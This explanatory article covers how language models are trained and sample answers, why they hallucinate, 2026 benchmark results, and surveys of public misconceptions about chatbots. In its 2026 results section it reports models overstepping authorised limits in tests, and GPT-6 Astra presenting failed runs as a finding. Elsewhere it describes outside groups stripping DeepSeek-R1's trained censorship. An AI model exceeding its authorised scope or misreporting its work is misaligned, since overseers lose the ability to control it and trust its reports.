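# Public understanding of how large language models work, and why users overtrust AI tools

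## How a language model produces an answer and why some answers are wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is trained on large amounts of text to give a probability for each possible next token, and it uses these probabilities to write. LLMs are the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also power agents, products in which ordinary software carries out actions specified by the model's output, such as running commands or changing files.

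Anyone who uses a chatbot has a mental model of it, an idea of how it works that guides what they ask and what they check. Many people suppose that a chatbot looks up its answers, which leads them to expect accuracy, or that it runs on rules its programmers wrote, which leads them to expect obedience. Neither idea describes the model itself, although the product built around it may well include a search engine and some hand-written rules.

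### How developers train a model

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then computes a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of about 0.51, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.30. The software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over an enormous body of text.

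Training produces an approximation of how language continues from the preceding text, "not a table of canned completions," as the psychologist Lin (2026) puts it in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Nobody types facts into the model. Its weights encode Einstein's date of birth only because that made many sentences about him easier to predict. The training penalty doesn't directly depend on truth, either. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), a plain-language companion to a research paper of the same name, points out that no statement in the pretraining text is labeled true or false.

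A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of several candidate answers they prefer, and software adjusts the weights to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. Lin stresses that both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the assistant is not a separate layer on top of a neutral original. After post-training, the weights stay fixed, and ordinary conversations do not change them.

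### From a question to an answer

When a user types a question, the product's software places it in the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time, along with much other text. The system prompt, a set of instructions from a company or developer, usually comes near the top, before the user's own words. The conversation so far, any web pages or documents the software has retrieved, and the new question follow. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. A sentence in the system prompt affects the answer only by making some continuations more probable and others less, as every other sentence in the window does.

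Trigram models, the standard in the 1980s and 1990s, show what the window contributes. They predicted each word from only the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She lost it and was completely out of", which should end in "her mind". A trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot distinguish this sentence from the same one beginning with "He". If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Today's models take in whole documents, but information that is in neither the weights nor the window still cannot affect the answer.

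From the window the model computes one probability distribution over the next token. The product's software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text, and so on until the answer is complete. Picking is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. With temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

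new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose someone asks what year a small-town bridge opened and, for simplicity, that each year is a single token. The model gives 1931 a probability of 0.6, 1932 a probability of 0.3 and 1928 a probability of 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three numbers become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution instead.

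| Candidate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 1932 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1928 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different years. In this example, that happens 54% of the time at temperature 1 and about 35% of the time at temperature 0.5. Longer answers are much more likely to differ, because each token picked becomes part of the context for the next one. Over ten choices like this one in a row at temperature 0.5, two answers have a little over a 1% chance of agreeing throughout. A developer can remove the variation by having the model always pick the most probable token, but it will then answer 1931 every time, even if the bridge opened in 1932.

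In the example, the model gave "1931" a probability of only 0.6, but the user never sees that number. The date looks the same on the screen as one with a probability of 0.999. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, since it wrote "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Each answer on its own looks like a fact somebody looked up, and a user would have to repeat the question to see that the model was uncertain.

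### The model and the product around it

A language model on its own only returns probabilities. Searching the web, remembering a user's name, refusing a request with a stock message or sending an email all require software around the model. Much confusion about what "the AI" does comes from treating the model and this software as one thing. In a product with tools, the model may write a search query in a set format. The software recognises the format, runs the search and puts the results into the context window, and the model then continues writing. An agent repeats this loop, with tools that can also run commands and change files.

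Access to outside tools can greatly improve accuracy. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected OpenAI's Codex model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The underlying model had not changed, so it makes little sense to judge a model's accuracy without knowing what the product lets it consult. A search button also doesn't guarantee that the model searched before answering, or that it reported the results correctly.

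For memory, Lin distinguishes what training has left in the weights, what is currently in the context window, and what the product stores elsewhere, such as logs, user profiles and files. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has normally fetched the name from storage and pasted it into the window. Some agents also write their own instructions. According to *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations*, a newsletter issue from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hermes Agent writes a new instruction file after it has worked on a problem for a long time or fixed an error, and a background program archives files that go unused for more than 90 days. To its owner, the agent seems to learn from experience, and in a sense it does, but what it learns is stored in a folder of text files. Products may also run filters, which are separate programs that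 check what goes into the model or comes out of it. Filters can stop an answer that the model has already written, which a system prompt cannot do.

The popular description of an LLM as "just autocomplete" is correct about the mechanism, and it helps correct the idea that the program consults a store of verified facts. But it is a very poor guide to what LLMs can do. Post-training has changed which continuations are probable, tools supply information that the weights lack, and a model has to represent a lot about mathematics to predict the next token of a sound proof. Lin lists "just autocomplete" among six misconceptions about LLMs, along with the opposite error of taking the model for a mind with beliefs and intentions.

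The slogan also wrongly suggests that models make errors because they write one word at a time and can start sentences that they cannot finish truthfully. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, writing this way means no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Their explanation of errors would apply to any program fitted to the distribution of human language, whatever order it wrote its words in.

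### Why false answers come out fluent and confident

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two sources, one in each stage of training.

The argument about pretraining rests on a comparison between two tasks, producing a valid statement and recognising one. Recognising looks easier, and they show that in a precise sense it is. Take any base model and turn it into a recogniser: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. Now test this recogniser on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. If it often fails, the model must also often produce falsehoods when it writes. With V for the set of valid statements, E for the set of plausible errors and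 a threshold of 1/|E|, the result is

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of recognition mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the total probability that the model puts on above-threshold statements departs from their share in the training text.

The result follows from the two kinds of mistake a recogniser can make. The first is to accept a falsehood because its probability is above the threshold of 1/|E|. If the recogniser accepts a fifth of all falsehoods, the model is putting at least a fifth of its total probability on falsehoods. The second mistake is to reject a true statement because its probability is below the threshold. If δ is small, the model must give statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. The true ones can account for very little of this, at most 1/|E| each, so nearly all of it falls on falsehoods. The factor of 2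 appears because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the penalty. |V|/|E| is also tiny for questions with many wrong answers, such as a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For such questions, the formula therefore implies that the model will produce errors at about twice the rate at which it fails to recognise them.

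Recognition fails on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a birthday. It seldom fails on spelling or matching brackets, which follow patterns that a model can learn from examples. A model can retain an arbitrary fact only if the fact appeared often enough in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting error rate with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. They also show that a calibrated model can get close to this bound, so the estimate is fairly tight for facts without a pattern. It also fits everyday experience with chatbots, which are dependable about Einstein but much less so about a local councillor.

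All this holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, but real training text contains many false ones, which a model can also learn. Other errors come from how models represent text. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 gave "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, one.

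Post-training ought to deal with much of this by teaching a model to answer "I don't know". That it does so only in part is, on the paper's account, a matter of how the field keeps score. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about something. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, abstaining earns 0, and so guessing pays. Now let each error cost 3 points. The average for guessing becomes 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and the model should abstain. In general, if an error costs k points, a guess is worth making only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k), which for a cost of 3 is 75%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, a slip: its own formula gives 3.)

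Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine use all-or-nothing grading, with no credit for abstaining. Figures that OpenAI published for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how this affects rankings. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error loses one point, it scores −51 on a hundred questions and the newer one scores −4. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the newer model ahead. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the instructions of mainstream tests. In a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala (2025) goes further and argues that post-training destroys the calibration that base models have.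 Charts of GPT-4 reprinted in the paper fit this claim, with confidence and correctness well matched before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The main objection is that the paper does not show that all-or-nothing grading causes hallucinations. It proves that guessing maximises such scores and documents that they are widespread, but it reports no experiment comparing hallucinations in otherwise identical models trained under the two kinds of grading. Benchmarks mostly measure finished models, and OpenAI concedes in its companion piece that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations"; it argues that they set incentives for the people who build models. That is plausible, but the SimpleQA figures seem to weaken the argument. OpenAI got a model to abstain on half of the questions while the leaderboards still graded in the old way, so a company can evidently reduce false answers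 before the leaderboards change.

Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable however models are graded. Their counterexample is a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but the critics have a point, because it also answers almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, according to which a model that generalises beyond its training data must, for broad classes of languages, either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses. A developer can reduce false answers by having a model say "I don't know" more often, but how often users would tolerate that is as much a commercial question as a technical one.

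### How often leading models err in late 2026

Models have become far more reliable since 2025, though the improvement varies heavily by task and is greatest where answers are short and checkable. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that some models scored close to 100% on easy tests of factual recall. Models have also become better at staying within authorised limits. In a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without the finished product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

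Models do less well on whole pieces of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks that its staff routinely do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. It also reported that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

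One failure shows how a false statement can arise in work that looks competent. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt that finding.

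Newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work tasks, and none met the standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results. However, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and the group now partly automates that step.

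Tests by other organisations show similar results, though the numbers differ. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The Decoder's news report on the index, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gives 16.1% and says the rise took eight months. In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on long office tasks with thousands of untidy input files. Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% on a deliberately hard set of expert tasks in fields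 such as chip design, law and finance.

The same generation of models can score 98% on one test and 3% on another, partly because tests differ in difficulty and benchmark makers look for tasks that models still fail. Another reason is that errors accumulate when a task has many requirements. If a report has to satisfy twenty criteria and a model meets each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy all twenty in about 4% of cases. Such a model gets most things right in nearly every document, yet almost every document contains a mistake. The 85% figure is the relevant one for somebody who asks a chatbot a single factual question, while the 4% figure matters to somebody who forwards the finished report to a client.

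### Overtrust, overreliance and calibration

Users overtrust an AI tool when they have more confidence in it than its reliability warrants. This attitude is distinct from overreliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output without the checking that its reliability calls for. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) makes the same distinction, and its example of overreliance is a programmer who accepts generated code that contains a security hole.

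Overtrust and overreliance often occur together, but a person can show one without the other. Someone who believes that 95% of a chatbot's answers are right, when in fact 80% are, overtrusts it. If she still verifies each answer before using it, she does not overrely on it. A colleague who correctly estimates 80% but pastes the answers in unread to meet a deadline overrelies on the chatbot without overtrusting it. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system more than their trust in it would explain. People can also underrely on a system, ignoring output that is good enough to use and so missing correct answers. Researchers have found this in people who avoided a machine after seeing it make a mistake.

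Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The term applies both to a model's probabilities and to a person's confidence in a model's answers. Users have little to calibrate by, because they don't see the model's probabilities and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, models tend to state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. A survey in which 70% of people say they trust a chatbot does not by itself show overtrust, because that depends on what they use it for. The same confidence could be well placed for a textbook calculation but badly misplaced for a research plan.

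## What people think happens when they ask a chatbot a question

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots. They weighted the answers to represent the adult population and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The organisations wrote mainly about attitudes to AI, but they also released their data, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to find out how much people understood.

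| Subject of the question | Accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What chatbots do | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How they learned to write | From huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What happens after a question | The system predicts which words should come next: 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; it follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%; a person in the background writes the answer: 6% |
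| What "hallucination" means | The system makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

Using chatbots did little to correct these ideas. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Slightly fewer users than non-users knew what hallucination means (49% against 52%), though a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Frequent users and college graduates did better, however, on the question of how chatbots learned to write. Gen Z respondents were the most likely to get that question right, while older people tended to answer that programmers wrote the rules.

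However, regular users do feel that they understand how AI works. In the summer of 2026, the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project led by Rutgers University, asked 5,154 American adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, and that respondents judged an average of 48% of the statements correctly. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. Tossing a coin for each statement would give an average of 50%. If respondents could also answer "don't know", some of the missing points would reflect admitted ignorance rather than mistaken beliefs.

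Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Comparing daily users with everyone else can't quite show this, because people already comfortable with technology may have been the first to use AI tools daily. The trend over time fits her conclusion. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who said they understood the basics from 50% to 59%.

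These results also make it hard to interpret surveys in which people rate their own understanding. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a national survey of 330 people, 35% rated their awareness of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) as elevated or very high. Fewer than 11% gave their technical understanding the top rating. The respondents were modest about their technical understanding, but we can't tell from their ratings how they thought the technology worked.

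### What the wrong pictures lead people to expect

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database can reasonably assume that somebody put those answers there and probably checked them. Errors should then be rare, and a question the database doesn't cover should get no answer, but a language model often gives a fluent answer to such a question anyway.

Some people trust AI because they think it looks up its answers. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. One respondent never checked results and believed AI tools "because they provide responses from existing data available on the web". Another trusted AI because "it has access to the entire internet". A third had much the same picture of AI but called it "notoriously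 inaccurate" because it gets information from Reddit and other forums where anyone can say anything. This person looks for reputable sources that confirm what the AI has written.

So believing that a chatbot looks up its answers doesn't by itself make people trust it, and much depends on which source they think it uses. Mishra suspects that the database idea may cause many of the problems with AI misinformation. That is plausible, but the analysis does not compare how much people trust chatbots when they hold different beliefs about how they work.

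A program that follows rules treats the same case the same way every time, and when it goes wrong, its makers can find and correct the faulty rule. People who believe that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules may therefore expect one more rule to remove a fault for good, and may think a company that leaves a known fault in place is careless. But a language model has no such rule to correct. Its developers can add a sentence to the system prompt, which only changes how likely each response is, or train the model further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. Some products also have rule-based filters outside the model, but these stop only what their rules cover.

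Most of Kelley and colleagues' respondents thought that generative AI fails to follow the instructions in a prompt at least sometimes. They may still believe that it follows rules written by programmers, just as people who expect a computer to follow its program also expect it to crash.

Among the Searchlight and Tavern respondents, 21% said that a chatbot follows a prewritten script. A chatbot that worked this way would be safer than one that worked in either of the other ways respondents could choose, because somebody would have approved every sentence in advance. The idea may come from older customer-service bots, many of which did follow scripts.

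### How far the multiple-choice answers can be trusted

Multiple-choice questions make people choose between explanations they may never have considered. The shares for the four answers about what happens after a question add up to 100%, so they include people who had no idea. But guessing can't explain the whole result. People who picked at random would have chosen the person in the background as often as any other answer, and only 6% of the sample chose that. So at most 24% guessed blindly, and at least 39% of the sample had some reason for choosing the database, though for some it may only have been that it sounded the most sensible.

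Some of the wrong answers are partly right. Post-training does use example answers, which is fairly close to people typing in answers to millions of questions. The item on hallucination tests knowledge of jargon. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, only 2% said that it never does, and a majority said that it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. Some of the people who thought hallucination meant seeing images probably know that chatbots invent things.

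A more serious difficulty is that chatbots now often do look things up. For *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* ("Between search engine and conversation partner", 2026), Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of a German state, surveyed 2,009 chatbot users about political topics. When users chose the topic themselves, 67% of their opening prompts triggered a web search, compared with 38% when they had to ask about a made-up headline. For follow-up prompts, the figures were 47% and 24%.

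A German user who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers may therefore be right about the first answer and wrong about the second. Medienanstalt NRW notes that users can hardly tell whether the chatbot has searched. Its figures cover only politics, where many questions are topical and therefore more likely to trigger a search. Users turned to chatbots more often for everyday practical problems (56%) and health (48%) than for political information (24%), and chatbots may well search at a different rate when answering practical and health questions.

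None of the four answers in the American survey described a chatbot that searches the web and then writes a response from what it finds. Someone who had seen ChatGPT list its sources might reasonably have picked the database answer as the closest. People are also used to talking about chatbots as if they look up answers. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 poll of Americans, 60% said they had used AI to "look up the answer to a question", though the wording was YouGov's.

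Even when a chatbot searches the web, the database answer is wrong in an important way, because the model writes its own text from the pages the search returns and may misreport them. Searching does improve accuracy, though. Lin cites a result on FreshQA, a test of factual questions that includes some with changing answers, in which adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6–49.0%. A user who knows that a search took place has good reason to be more confident and can open the links to check, but most don't seem to. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports from an Ipsos study for a British publishers' trade body that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

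Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 adults an open question about which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots came first with 29%, robots and science fiction had 8%, and search engines had 3%. The open format avoided suggesting answers, but the question was about what people associate with AI, not how they think chatbots work. Someone can name ChatGPT first and still think it works like a search engine, so the results are hardly evidence against the idea that people think chatbots look up their answers.

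Interviews and focus groups reveal more about how people reason. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, found that laypeople build their theories of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from how chatbots respond to them, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. A search engine is the obvious comparison, since it also takes a question and returns an answer. Lin also cites a study by Brachman and colleagues in which users confused generating text with searching for it. Some people therefore do think chatbots look answers up, though fewer than 45% might well have chosen that answer if the survey had offered a fifth option.

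### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin (*PNAS Nexus*) describes six mistaken ideas about LLMs that occur among researchers, journalists and policymakers as well as the general public. Each is a true point mistaken for an account of the whole system. Lin explains them with four distinctions: between what a model was trained to do and how the finished product behaves; between the range of answers a model might give and the one it gives; between information in the weights, in the context window and in outside storage; and between doing a task well and being an agent with beliefs and intentions.

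| Misconception | What is true in it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Base models learn to predict the next token | Post-training and tools change what the product can do |
| LLMs give the average of the internet | Training fits the common patterns in text | Bland answers usually come from settings, prompts and post-training |
| LLMs only repeat memorised text | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
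| Chatbots remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed and the context window is limited | Products may store information elsewhere and reuse it |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Training changes the weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill doesn't prove that a model has beliefs, and the lack of a human-like mind doesn't make the skill unreal |

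Lin's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how many people hold each belief. Lin did apply it to the AI policies of SAGE, a major scientific publisher, and of two psychology associations, and found language that fits five of the six beliefs. For instance, SAGE warns that LLMs could reproduce large chunks of existing text, which Lin thinks encourages people to imagine a lookup table and overlook the more common problem of uncredited paraphrase. The exception was the removable filter, which the policies barely discuss. There is no good estimate of how common that belief is, although it most directly affects what people expect from safety measures.

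### Safety training as a removable filter

Lin describes the view that a company first builds a neutral model and then adds a thin layer that makes it polite and has it refuse certain requests. People who hold this view believe the model underneath is franker and would give its real opinions if somebody removed the layer.

A base model picks up the norms, gaps and biases of the text it was trained on, so it is not the neutral core that people imagine beneath a chatbot's filter. The frank conversationalist they imagine there would itself be largely a product of post-training. Post-training does not leave a separate layer, so no one can simply lift the refusals off.

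DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is censored by both a filter and its training. In the official app, software on DeepSeek's servers monitors questions and answers, and can interrupt or overwrite a response about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the political status of Taiwan. DeepSeek could switch off this filter without changing the model. But the weights have also been through post-training under state-mandated constraints, so some of the censorship is in the model itself. Lin reports that when a question mixes a sensitive matter with other things, the model may drop its step-by-step reasoning once it reaches the sensitive part, which a filter on top of an unchanged model would not cause.

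Outside groups have nevertheless removed much of the censorship. One approach was to train R1 further on factual answers to questions it had previously refused. The resulting versions refused less and kept their ability to reason. Another was to find and remove the weights most closely associated with censorship, which caused little loss on standard tests. Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial but partly editable part of what the model had learned. So "removable" is a much more accurate part of the misconception than "filter" or "neutral", at least for someone who has the weights and the skill to retrain them.

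The word "filter" also suggests that something checks every answer before it reaches the user, so a harmful answer could get through only if the check missed it. But a model can refuse without a separate program checking its answers, because training makes refusals more likely in situations resembling those it covered. Users of a closed product can seldom tell whether a refusal came from training or from an outside filter. Lin suggests comparing a model before and after post-training with the outside filters held constant, but only the company can do this for models such as those behind ChatGPT.

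### What people think a chatbot remembers

Confusion about memory is easier to document, because researchers have asked users about it directly. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China. The main example was ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from conversations for use in later ones. The interviewers found four views of the feature.

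Some participants thought that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. This is true of the context window, and it explains their sensible habit of starting a new chat when the old one got stuck on a bad instruction, but stored memories carry over between conversations. Others thought that the model continuously trains on what they type. One of them worried about the data "being used for training from the very beginning". Training isn't continuous, but the worry has some basis, since companies may keep logs and use them to train later models.

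A third group, often people with some technical background, came closest to an accurate description. One described memory as the model's summary of the input, and another imagined a system that picks out important points and stores them separately. The rest said they didn't know, and people in every group were unsure. Even a participant who did AI research had never used the feature. All 18 participants were between 19 and 27, and most were at university or had degrees, so a broader sample would probably know less.

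People's beliefs about a chatbot's memory affect what they tell it and what they expect back. Suppose someone mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe in a new chat on Friday. If she thinks the model learned about the allergy on Monday, she won't repeat it, and the recipe may contain nuts unless the software stored the detail and retrieved it. If she thinks closing the chat erased everything, she may share health information less carefully. A reply such as "I'll remember that" doesn't show that the detail will be available later, because the model can write those words whether or not the software saves anything.

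Lin gives good advice in recommending that users ask where a product stores information and who can reuse it, but Lin's criticism of the American Psychological Association seems a bit harsh. The association warns authors that the organisation running an AI tool will probably have access to what they enter. Lin objects that this groups together products with very different storage rules, but an author who can't inspect those rules is wise to assume they offer little protection.

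People are also unsure which companies receive their data. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through most of the steps of booking a New York hotel, once with Gemini and once with ChatGPT. Gemini used Google's own hotel search, while ChatGPT used Expedia's. The participants then drew diagrams of where the information had gone. Their ChatGPT diagrams were simpler and more alike, and they trusted ChatGPT more, even though that booking involved a second company. Wang and colleagues attribute the greater trust to the simpler mental picture. The study had few participants and compared only two brands, so the difference in trust may also reflect what participants already thought of Google.

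### Whether people think a chatbot has a mind

Few people say that current AI is conscious, at least when a survey explains what that would mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a viewpoint of one's own, from which one sees or hears things and feels pleasure or pain. The median member of the public put the chance that AI systems already had it at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave much larger figures.

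Most of the public, though, thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such task for which a majority of the researchers agreed. Someone who holds the public's view and finds a chatbot to be a good therapist has reason to conclude that it feels something, so the 5% figure may not have held as chatbots improved.

People seem more willing to say that AI assistants have intentions. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that in September 2025, 37% of Americans said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it doesn't, and 16% were unsure. Only 353 people answered, and the margin of error was 6.8 points, so it isn't clear which view is more common. It is also unclear what the 37% meant, since some may have been thinking of the maker's goals, such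 as making the assistant helpful or keeping people subscribed.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that researchers usually treat what users report as what they believe, but a person can say that ChatGPT is conscious without believing it. People can also imply that a chatbot is conscious without asserting it, for example by saying that it cares. What they say depends partly on how others describe the technology. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion version changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to LLMs.

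Whether users think of a chatbot as a mind matters most when it gives a faulty reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react to nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science or a lot of experience with LLMs treated these replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought ChatGPT had acted of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and some of their unease extended to AI in general.

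## How people judge whether an answer is right

People usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can seldom tell whether the reply is correct. Unless they check it elsewhere, they judge it by cues such as how smoothly it reads, how long it is, how confident it sounds, whether it gives a reason, and whether the tool answered an earlier question correctly. These cues are useful only if they are more common with right answers than with wrong ones.

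Fluency is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers recognised fewer of the errors when the answers were more plausible and fluent. It lists tone and length as other surface features that people treat as signs of expertise, especially when they are short of time.

### Comparing readers' confidence with the model's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025. The 301 participants, all US residents, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually followed by an explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing how confident the model was.

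Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that runs from high-school to professional level. The researchers picked 350 questions in ten subjects for each model. The third model, GPT-4o mini, answered 336 trivia questions in a few words each. The paper calls it GPT-4o, which is a larger model.

The researchers calculated the models' confidence from their token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. A model with a rescaled probability of 0.46 for C was 46% confident in C. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

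They also chose the questions so that the models' confidence would range widely, which brought in many hard ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o mini on 63%. On the 5,000 trivia questions the researchers selected from, GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time.

### Two ways to score confidence

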